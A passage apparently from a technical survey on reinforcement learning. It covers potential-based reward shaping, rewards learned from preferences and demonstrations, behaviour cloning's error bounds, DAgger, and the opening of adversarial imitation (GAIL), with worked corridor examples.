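$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so after $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of the policies and the gaps between their returns.

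### A corridor with one reward at the end

An agent can move left or right along a corridor of four squares, with a goal after the fourth. Moving left from square 1 leaves it in place. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The optimal value function $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy collects from state $s$. It is 1 in square 4 and falls by 10% with each square further back. The table shows the shaped reward for each move when the potential is $V^*$, with zero potential at the goal.

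| Square | Potential $V^*$ | Reward for moving right | Reward for moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.190 |

For example, moving left from square 3 gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. Moving right from square 4 gives the true reward of 1 plus 0.9 × 0 − 1, for a total of 0. Every left move has a negative shaped reward and every right move has a shaped reward of zero, so the agent can find the best policy by comparing immediate rewards. This makes $V^*$ the ideal potential, because the best policy's shaped return is zero from every state and the agent no longer has to learn how valuable each state is.

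Both rewards have the same best policy, which is to keep going right, but an agent can learn much faster from the shaped reward. Suppose an agent estimates the value of each move, starts all estimates at zero, always takes the move with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random. On the true reward, the estimates stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then it moves at random. Reaching the goal takes 20 moves on average with four squares and 10,100 with a hundred. On the shaped reward, a left move gets a negative estimate after one try, while the estimate for moving right stays at zero. The agent therefore makes at most one mistake per square and reaches the end of the hundred-square corridor in fewer than 300 moves.

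In practice, nobody knows $V^*$ in advance, and knowing it would leave little to learn, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. In a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and moves went the intended way at least 80 percent of the time, they estimated a state's value as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of even a perfect potential depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the true rewards. In the corridor, suppose all estimates start at −2 instead of zero. If the agent's first move in square 1 is left, the result is better than its estimate, so it keeps bumping into the wall forever. The remedy they derive is to shift the potential function. Adding 2 to the potential of every square except the goal makes the result of moving left worse than the estimate again. The benefit can also be small. *Benchmarking Potential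 Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping barely sped up learning compared with ordinary shaping, although it was much less sensitive to the size of the added rewards.

The guarantee can also fail when a terminal state has nonzero potential. For example, the corridor might have an exit beside square 1 that ends the episode without reward and has a potential of 2. Leaving from square 1 then gives a shaped return of 0.9 × 2 − 0.729 = 1.071, while walking to the goal gives 0, so the best policy is to leave. This happens because the episode ends before a later step can subtract the exit's potential. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero fixes this, since leaving then gives a return of −0.729.

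Time limits cause the same problem, because an episode that stops after $H$ steps leaves the term $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ in the return. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the true one. Setting the last state's potential to zero removes the term, but then every episode that fails to reach the goal has the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps the term, giving up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy in exchange for faster learning.

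### Preferences that reward progress

Fitting a reward to comparisons can produce something like a shaping potential, even though nobody designs one. In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, 700 synthetic labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400 labels, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. The labels contain no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave positive reward to any behaviour that was usually followed by high reward.

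The format of the data makes this plausible. Each label compared two 1.5-second clips (15 to 60 steps each), and the model fits only the total reward of a clip. A reward of 1 on the last step of a clip therefore fits a label exactly as well as the same total spread over the steps before it. Clips that end slightly earlier could distinguish the two, but the 1,400 labels may include few of them.

The evidence for an advantage is weak, though, because the curves are averages of five runs and the difference is small. Christiano and colleagues also added a bonus for less predictable actions when agents trained on the learned reward, to keep them exploring while the reward changed. Some of the improvement could come from that bonus.

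Human labels helped more on Ant, the four-legged robot, where they clearly beat synthetic ones. Contractors were told to prefer whichever robot was standing upright and to consider speed only if both or neither were. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The contractors were in effect ranking behaviour by a different rule from the true reward, which helped because a robot that has fallen over can't run. This result comes from a single run with human labels.

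Enduro shows the mechanism most clearly. Random driving rarely earns points in this game, and synthetic labels don't help because they reflect only the score. The human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, so an agent got some reward for merely catching up. An agent trained with 5,500 of their labels beat one trained on the true score by the same algorithm, but was only comparable to DQN, the other algorithm, trained on the true score. The human labels made up for weak exploration, which a better-suited optimiser could also do. Again, there was only one run with human labels.

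The other Atari games show that this is far from a general rule. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic labels never matched those trained on the true reward. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Human shaping even hurt performance in later Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues.

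### A reward that starts out generous

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) compares a learned reward with the true reward on an instruction-following task. The agent moves coloured blocks around a grid to satisfy one of 990 commands, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The true reward is 1 when the arrangement satisfies the command and 0 otherwise.

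Their method, AGILE, is related to adversarial imitation and learns from pictures of finished arrangements. A discriminator sees an instruction and a picture of the grid, and learns to distinguish the examples from arrangements the agent produced. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the discriminator gives its arrangement a probability above one half of being a goal, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the agent with the standard A3C algorithm and repeated each experiment five times.

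AGILE learned the task more easily than plain A3C did on the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues then gave the true-reward agent an extra training task, in which it replayed the moments before a reward and predicted whether the reward would be positive. This made the agent connect instructions with arrangements, and its success rate rose to 99.9 percent, against 99.5 percent for AGILE. The learned reward's advantage had therefore come from a weakness of plain A3C. AGILE's result is still impressive, because the true-reward agent could check any arrangement against a programmed rule, while AGILE had to infer the rule from examples. It needed more than 100,000 examples for its best performance and reached 60 percent with 8,000.

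The researchers suggest that an accidental curriculum caused the early advantage. In the first 20 million steps, between 20 and 50 percent of the discriminator's positive judgements were wrong, depending on the settings. The agent therefore earned rewards for arrangements that only resembled the goal, and had to match the goal more closely as the discriminator improved. Rewarding a wrong arrangement changes the task for as long as the reward lasts, so this isn't potential-based shaping. The false rewards did no lasting harm because they became rare, and the discriminator's accuracy peaked at 99.5 percent. Training a new agent from scratch on the final, frozen discriminator would test the curriculum hypothesis. The reward would be about as sparse as the true one, so most of the early advantage should disappear if the hypothesis is right.

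AGILE also needed a safeguard against the opposite mistake. The discriminator trains on the agent's arrangements as examples of failure, but a good agent often succeeds. The discriminator then learns to reject correct arrangements, and the agent gets worse. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's arrangements by the discriminator's score and discarded the highest-scoring ones as probable successes. Keeping only the lowest-scoring quarter worked best. Keeping more made training faster at first, but performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps, so stopping the comparison early would have favored the worse setting.

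### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Labellers rewarded progress in Enduro, which may reflect how people compare clips in general. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in which an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the model predicts no preference, but most people would choose the first.

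Their alternative is that people judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. The optimal advantage measures this for a single action:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

Knox and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry formula but add up the advantages in each clip instead of the rewards. In the example, the steps towards the goal have a total advantage of 0 and the steps away from it have a total of −4, so the model predicts a 98 percent chance that a person prefers the first clip. In a grid world where they collected human preferences, this model predicted people's choices better than the usual one.

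Only the quantity being summed differs, so researchers who fit the usual model to such choices learn an estimate of the advantage and call it a reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an agent trains on this estimate. If the estimate is exact, the mistake doesn't change the best policies, because the best action in every state gets a reward of 0 and the others get less. The corridor table lists these advantages, because shaping with $V^*$ as the potential turns the reward into $A^*$.

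Knox and colleagues tested the speed-up in 100 randomly generated grid worlds with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error. In each world, they learned the advantage from 100,000 synthetic preferences. Q-learning was faster on the learned advantage than on the true reward, and faster still on the exact advantage. But they had tuned the algorithm's settings on learned advantage functions, which may have favoured the learned advantage.

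An estimated advantage can do harm if its highest value in some state isn't zero. Comparisons of equally long clips don't reveal a constant added to every step. If we add 0.2 to every entry in the corridor's table, finishing from square 4 gives a reward of 0.2. Going back and forth between squares 4 and 3 gives 0.01, then 0.2, repeating forever, for a discounted return of 1. The agent therefore avoids the goal, although moving right still has the highest immediate reward in every square.

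Knox and colleagues looked at loops, paths that return to the state where they began. Without discounting, if any loop has a positive total reward under the learned function, the best policy under that function never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the best policy finishes as soon as finishing gives a higher total than continuing. Either behavior is harmful when the real task calls for the opposite. In 1,080 runs on very small grids, training on the function as a reward and simply taking the action it values most gave different results in only 75. The loop totals correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of those.

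One remedy is for the agent to take the highest-valued action in each state, without any reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change which action that is. This method is also simpler if people judge by advantage. The other remedy is to extend the clips past the end of the episode and fix the reward at zero for every later step, which gives the model a reference point. In the experiments, extending the clips brought the highest values closer to zero, but not all the way.

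Knox and colleagues argue that mistaking an advantage for a reward is mostly not a problem for language models. Developers usually treat each response as a complete task, so the model learns to produce the response with the highest score, which is also the right way to use an advantage. The mistake would matter if developers added up the scores over a long conversation. The gap between a reward model's scores for good and bad responses also affects how quickly a language model learns from it.

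### The best reward for a limited agent

Shaping starts from a given reward and tries to keep its best policies. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dropped that restriction and asked which reward makes a particular agent most successful. They measure success with a fitness function $F$, which scores everything the agent does over its lifetime $h$, including its mistakes while learning. The optimal reward is

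$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where the average runs over environments and over lifetimes of the agent learning from $r$. This turns the rollout test into a way of choosing rewards, with the agent's limits built in. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gave the question its name and tied it to "bounded agents" in the subtitle.

In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step it isn't hungry. Drinking earns no fitness directly, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, using the best learning rate and amount of exploration for each. Many produced higher fitness than the best reward based on eating alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best of these gave a hungry agent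 −0.05 when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it wasn't. A much larger penalty for thirst made the agent drink too much and eat too little.

A second experiment used two boxes that contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave the agent slightly more reward when a box was half open. The agent therefore learned to open boxes before they held food, and it could eat as soon as the food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating could only start learning to open them then.

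These rewards aren't potential-based, so an agent with unlimited time isn't guaranteed to behave well under them. Such an agent wouldn't need them, because it would do best by maximising fitness directly. Which of two rewards is better can therefore depend on the agent.

### Progress scores learned from video

Robotics researchers now learn dense rewards, which give feedback at nearly every step, from data that contain no rewards. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) uses videos of someone completing a task. It trains a network to score the later of two frames from the same video higher, using the Bradley-Terry formula that others apply to human preferences. The score serves as a measure of progress, and nobody has to label the frames because their order shows which should score higher.

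A progress score resembles a value function, so it would be a natural potential. But Yang and colleagues reward the agent for the score itself, not for its change from one step to the next, so the shaping theorem doesn't apply and the added reward can change which policy is best. If the corridor agent received the value of each square it entered, and 1 for the goal, finishing from square 4 would earn 1, while going back and forth between squares 4 and 3 forever would earn about 9.5.

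Yang and colleagues were more concerned about states that never appear in the videos. The network has no basis for scoring these states and may score them highly, which a policy can exploit. They therefore multiplied the progress score by a term from a discriminator that favours states resembling those in the videos. They used the combined reward for tabletop tasks in simulation and on a real robot arm.

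Newer methods often change the reward while the policy trains, as the 2026 robot method based on success probabilities does. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the probability of success is a value function, so it could serve as a potential. The classical guarantee covers only fixed potentials, but Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that vary with time, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). The sum still cancels if each step subtracts exactly the potential that the previous step added. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of adaptive rewards, including ones that use large pretrained models, and describes the relation between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains as unresolved.

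### Telling shaping from a changed objective

A learned reward that trains a better policy than the true reward may or may not have the same best policies. In a small problem without discounting, experimenters can check the extra reward by adding it up around every loop. Potential-based shaping always adds up to zero, whereas the bicycle designer's bonus adds up to 3. A reward that fails this check isn't necessarily harmful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies, and they include more than potential-based shaping. For instance, an extra penalty of 5 for every left move in the corridor fails the check, but going right is still the best policy.

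In larger problems, the simplest test is to train for longer. If the learned reward is only a better-shaped version of the true one, the agent trained on the true reward should catch up, and both agents should level off at the same return. If the objective has changed, the learned return may keep rising while the true return stalls or falls. Christiano and colleagues saw a changed objective in Pong when they collected all the labels at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. Early on, this would look like progress, because a beginner loses most rallies.

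More training doesn't help an agent that never finds the true reward. In a very long corridor, the gap between agents trained on the learned and true rewards may persist however long they train. Trying a stronger optimiser on both rewards is then more informative, as the extra prediction exercise was for AGILE and DQN was for Enduro. If the agent trained on the true reward catches up, the learned reward had been compensating for the first optimiser's weakness.

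Changing the environment's dynamics can expose errors in a learned reward that training in the original environment would never reveal. Potential-based shaping is in principle robust to such changes, because the potentials cancel whatever the dynamics are. A learned advantage may not be, even if it was perfect in the original environment. For example, if the corridor agent's controls are swapped, the "right" command moves it left. The term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ depends on the square the agent actually enters, so it still guides the agent to the goal. A stored table of advantages still gives a reward of 0 for the "right" command and a negative reward for the other one. The best policy under that table is now to press "right" forever, which keeps the agent against the left wall.

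Bahdanau and colleagues ran a test of this kind by making red square blocks impossible to move. Almost all the instructions remained feasible, but some of the agent's old solutions no longer worked. On instructions that mentioned a red square, its success rate fell from 98 to 52 percent. Further training on the frozen discriminator raised it to 69.3 percent, so the learned reward contained some information about the goal that didn't depend on the old solutions. The remaining gap could come from errors in the reward or from too little retraining. Giving a copy of the same agent equal extra training on the true reward would separate these two causes.

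## Why does behaviour cloning fail, and when does it succeed?

Behaviour cloning is the cheapest baseline for a learned reward, because it needs only the demonstrations. It adjusts a policy to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible. For $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, the usual loss is

$$L(\pi)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $(s^i_t,a^i_t)$ is step $t$ of demonstration $i$. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 pays 0.11 for that step, and one that gives it 0.1 pays 2.3. For continuous actions such as steering angles, researchers often minimise the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action instead.

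This sum includes only states that the demonstrator reached. Once the clone is in control, its own actions determine which states come next, and a small steering error can take it to a part of the road that no recording shows. It wasn't trained on such places, so it is more likely to make another error there and drift further. Statisticians call this difference between the inputs in training and in use covariate shift. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, concludes that nobody learns to drive just by watching someone else.

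### Errors that grow with the square of the task's length

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a bound on how much return a clone can lose in this way. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, there is no discounting, and the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ always takes the same action in the same state. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the clone would choose a different action in the state the demonstrator reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $p_t$ over the $T$ steps.

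Until the clone first deviates, it passes through the same states as the demonstrator would. The probability that its first deviation comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $p_t$. From then on it may be lost, and the most it can lose is the reward of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Adding this up over all steps gives

$$G_R(\pi_E)-G_R(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

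With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 10 points out of a possible 100. If each error lost only one point and had no further consequences, the loss would be $T\varepsilon=0.1$. Over 200 steps, the bound rises to 40 points, while the loss without further consequences rises only to 0.2.

A clone can lose the full 10 points on average. This happens if it takes a fatal wrong turn at the first step 10 percent of the time and otherwise copies the demonstrator perfectly. Its average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001, but it loses all 100 points in one run out of ten. If errors are instead equally likely at every step and each one is fatal, the expected loss is about 4.9 points.

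Errors compound less when actions have little influence on later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested this on handwritten words, with a program that read one letter at a time and used its previous guess as a clue. Training it with the correct previous letter, as cloning does, gave 83.6 percent accuracy. Training it on its own guesses raised this to 85.5 percent. The gain was small because a wrong guess affects only one of the inputs for the next letter.

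### Asking the expert again

The method that trained the program on its own guesses is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. The policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labelled states to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. If a car drifts towards the edge of the road, the expert's labels provide examples of how to steer back.

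Now $\varepsilon$ measures errors in the states the learner itself visits, which removes the covariate shift. Let $u$ be the most points the learner can lose from a single mistake if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues showed that the learner then loses at most $uT\varepsilon$ points. If the expert can recover from any mistake with the loss of one point, the bound in the earlier example is 0.1. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ is 100 and the bound is 10 again, so DAgger helps only where recovery is possible. The guarantee also requires that the learner can represent a policy that makes few errors in all the states that come up during training.

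DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell. According to Bagnell, a driver trained by behaviour cloning fell three or four times per lap however much data it had, because expert laps are much alike and none shows how to recover.

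In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations never showed what to do when standing next to one. More demonstrations didn't help. The best DAgger policy travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could label any situation. People find labelling harder. In the kart game, a person had to give the right steering angle while the learner drove, without seeing the correction take effect.

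### Is a long task really harder to clone?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenged the view that cloning's error grows quadratically with the length of the task, $T$. The quadratic bound treats the error rate per step, $\varepsilon$, as fixed, but longer demonstrations contain more data, so $\varepsilon$ should fall as $T$ grows.

To see why, suppose the learner has 1,000 demonstrations and chooses among 1,000 deterministic policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. A policy that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in more than 1 percent of trajectories has a chance below $0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$ of agreeing with every demonstration. The chance that any such policy among the 1,000 agrees with them all is therefore at most about 4 percent. So with probability at least about 96 percent, any policy that fits all the demonstrations departs from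 the demonstrator in at most 1 percent of trajectories, whether these last 100 steps or 10,000.

The clone then loses at most 1 percent of the largest possible return $R_{\max}$. If every step is worth up to one point, this is 1 point over 100 steps and 2 points over 200, which is linear growth. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, it is 0.01 at any length. For a deterministic demonstrator and a finite set $\Pi$ of policies, the general result is

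$$G_R(\pi_E)-G_R(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor and a term for how certain the guarantee should be. The logarithmic loss matters here. Summed over a trajectory, it is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so minimising it fits entire trajectories. With a demonstrator who acts partly at random, the loss of return generally shrinks more slowly, with $\sqrt n$.

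Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert during training cannot improve on this in general without further assumptions about the policies. They cloned trained agents on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game Beamrider, and found no sign that cloning got worse as the horizon grew.

Their result assumes a set of policies whose size doesn't grow with the length of the task, which is reasonable when the same rule applies at every step. If the clone must learn a separate rule for each step, it has more to learn in a longer task. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2020 result by Rajaraman and colleagues for this case. With $S$ states, cloning loses up to about $T^2S/n$ points, and no other method that learns from demonstrations alone can guarantee much better. The loss can therefore grow with the square of the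 horizon without contradicting the newer analysis.

The other main condition is that the set of policies contains the demonstrator's own. Bagnell considers this kind of assumption far too strict in general. A robot may have different sensors from the person who demonstrates, or joints that can't make the same movements. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues argue that such a learner has to make some mistakes, and can only find out which ones are serious by acting in the environment.

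The kart's failure is therefore compatible with the newer theory. Its controller computed a steering angle as a weighted sum of the pixel colours in a 25-by-19 image. Such a controller can drive well, since one trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track. But a weighted sum of pixels can hardly reproduce a person's steering exactly, so extra laps could not reduce the error to zero. The steering angles were also continuous, and training minimised squared error, which the analysis of logarithmic loss doesn't cover.

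### Does learning a reward need fewer demonstrations?

Judging by earlier guarantees, learning a reward seemed to need more demonstrations than cloning, even though a method that learns a reward can plan or practise in the environment and cloning can't. With $n$ demonstrations, the guaranteed error shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it took four times as many demonstrations, and it grew with the square of the horizon. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) closed this gap for rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ features. It measures error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution of trajectories and the learned policy's, which is zero when the two are the same. If some reward in the set explains the expert and the dynamics are deterministic, this error shrinks like $d/n$. Cloning achieves the same rate, up to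 logarithmic factors, with a policy built from $d$ features.

They also showed that, with deterministic dynamics, fitting a reward by their method is equivalent to cloning with the choice of policies restricted to those that are optimal for some reward in the set. (These policies are slightly random because the objective includes a bonus for varied actions.) Learning a reward helps if this restriction excludes wrong policies and keeps the right one.

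Whether reward learning needs fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning depends on whether the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. The Pittsburgh taxi model needed only 22 weights for its reward, while a policy must specify a turn at every junction for every destination. By contrast, a simple rule such as "always follow the left wall" is easy to clone, but there may be no reward built from the available features that makes it optimal.

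The reward has another advantage if the true reward is also a weighted sum of the same features. Suppose two taxi drivers take different routes but average the same number of interstate miles, hard left turns and so on. Any weighted sum of these counts gives both drivers the same return, so the learner only has to match the average counts, which is easier than matching whole trajectories.

These guarantees assume that features are bounded and that different weights lead to different behaviour. If no reward in the set explains the expert, the learner is only guaranteed to come close to the best reward in the set. The comparison with cloning also ignores the computation needed to find an optimal policy for each reward, which in practice brings back the problem of a weak optimiser. The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect the two methods to perform similarly, but doesn't test this with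 experiments.

### Continuous actions

The argument with 1,000 policies relied on exact agreement with the demonstrator. With a continuous steering angle, a clone is almost never exactly right, so it deviates from the demonstrator in nearly every trajectory. Its success depends on whether the deviation shrinks or grows. A deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10 percent per step reaches 13.8 after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 10 percent per step becomes negligible.

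Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a clone's errors can grow exponentially even in a system that recovers from disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner is in, and the control that stabilises one destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any smooth, deterministic clone that imitates the expert well on the recorded states therefore makes one of the systems unstable, and its small errors grow exponentially.

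This also applies to inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning if they learn only from expert demonstrations and produce such a policy. If the system may be unstable to begin with, no kind of policy avoids the problem in the worst case.

One way around the result for stable systems is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without a new observation. With chunks of eight, a 100-step task has only 13 points at which the clone can react to its own errors. Another is to use a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action and can represent more complicated distributions of actions. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, ordinary cloning with squared error accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and adding chunking improved it further. However, random actions and no actions at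 all both eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settled down by itself.

Better data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. One way to get such data is to add noise while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this method alongside chunking.

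### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also fail through causal confusion, which means basing its actions on something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's reasons. Suppose a driver in city traffic alternates between driving for five seconds and waiting at a light for five seconds, and the clone makes ten decisions per second. If the clone receives its previous action as input, it can learn the rule "do the same again", which is wrong only once in every 50 decisions and so predicts the driver with 98 percent accuracy. But a clone that follows this rule will never move if it starts at a red light. A clone that responds to the lights but brakes briefly by mistake on 5 percent of its decisions completes the trip, despite its lower accuracy.

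Ignoring the lights adds little to the first clone's loss, because the lights matter in only 2 percent of the examples. More demonstrations of the same kind leave this percentage unchanged. DAgger raises it, because the expert labels as "drive" every moment that the car stands at a green light.

Causal confusion and covariate shift can be hard to tell apart in an experiment. The Mario player's inputs included its last six actions, so it may have got stuck partly by repeating those actions. Ross and colleagues blamed the lack of training examples of standing next to an obstacle, which would cause the same behaviour. Testing a clone with and without the past actions as input would help separate the two explanations.

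The demonstrator may also respond to something the clone doesn't observe, such as a siren that the recordings leave out. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a condition for deciding from a causal diagram whether cloning can still match the demonstrator.

### The demonstrator's level as a ceiling

A perfect copy of the demonstrator earns only the demonstrator's return. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that imitation is generally not meant to outperform the expert. In Enduro, even flawless imitation of the human demonstrator would have scored only about half as much as Ibarz and colleagues' reward-learning agent, which also had preference labels.

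A clone can outperform its demonstrator by averaging out random mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator makes a random mistake on one step in ten and otherwise takes the right action. About 12 percent of its 20-step runs are free of mistakes. A clone that always takes the most common recorded action in each state makes no mistakes. But it can't correct a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time, because the data contain nothing better to copy. A policy trained on a learned reward could in principle avoid that mistake, if the reward captures what the demonstrator was trying to do.

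### Good predictions and bad driving

The cloning loss on recordings set aside for testing is easy to compute, but it can mislead researchers choosing between clones. Bagnell reports that the kart clone's error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, which normally means that a model has learned well, yet the kart kept falling off the track. The held-out images also came from the expert's driving, so the error on them didn't measure what the clone would do near the edge.

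Prediction error can also be a poor guide to performance when cloning is only the first stage of training. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite several studies of language models in which a low cloning loss did not predict performance after further training, and sometimes accompanied worse performance because the model had become overconfident. They explain how this can happen with a clone that copies the recorded action frequencies. If the demonstrator uses an action 10 percent of the time in some state, and the data contain only five visits to that state, there is a 59 percent chance that the action never appears there. If it doesn't appear, the clone gives it a probability of zero in that state. Reinforcement learning that starts from this clone then never tries the action there, even if the task depends on it.

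One remedy is to keep the clone's actions more varied where the data are sparse. On simulated and real robot tasks, policies trained this way performed no worse than ordinary clones before reinforcement learning and improved more during it.

### Cloning as a baseline today

Cloning is now the standard first stage of training for both robots and language models, as Wagenmaker and colleagues describe. Developers train a policy to imitate a large set of demonstrations, then improve it, typically with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

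The robot policies differ from the cloned kart driver in ways that the theory suggests matter. Many are diffusion policies that predict chunks of actions, and they learn from far more varied data. Researchers usually justify diffusion policies by saying that people solve a task in several ways, which a simple policy would average. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies can help even when the expert does the task in only one way.

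Cloning is now used widely enough that the kart driver's method is no longer a fair baseline, though wide use alone doesn't show that cloning is sufficient. Wagenmaker and colleagues consider the second stage crucial for precision and for unfamiliar tasks. If a policy trained on a learned reward beats a clone that was trained with squared error and predicts one action at a time, the clone's design may explain the difference. For a robot task, the baseline should include a clone with action chunking and a more flexible policy, trained on the same demonstrations.

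The number of demonstrations matters just as much. With plenty of them, a good clone may match the demonstrator, leaving a learned reward little to add unless the policy it trains can outperform the demonstrator. Testing both methods with different numbers of demonstrations, such as 5, 50 and 500, would show whether the learned reward reduces the number needed or only makes up for a weak clone.

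## Why does adversarial imitation fail, and what is its reward worth afterwards?

Behaviour cloning trains only on situations the demonstrator reached. DAgger adds the situations the learner reaches, but an expert has to label them. Adversarial imitation also trains on the situations the learner reaches, but needs only the original recordings. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL.

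### Matching where the demonstrator goes

GAIL tries to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which records how often a policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits counting less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

If the true reward depends only on the state and action, a policy's expected return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$ over all states and actions, where $\rho_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure. A learner with the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator therefore earns the same return, whatever the true reward is. A clone that drifts off the road has a different occupancy measure because it spends time on the verge, even if it copies the demonstrator perfectly on the road.

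The learner and the discriminator play a game with opposite aims:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

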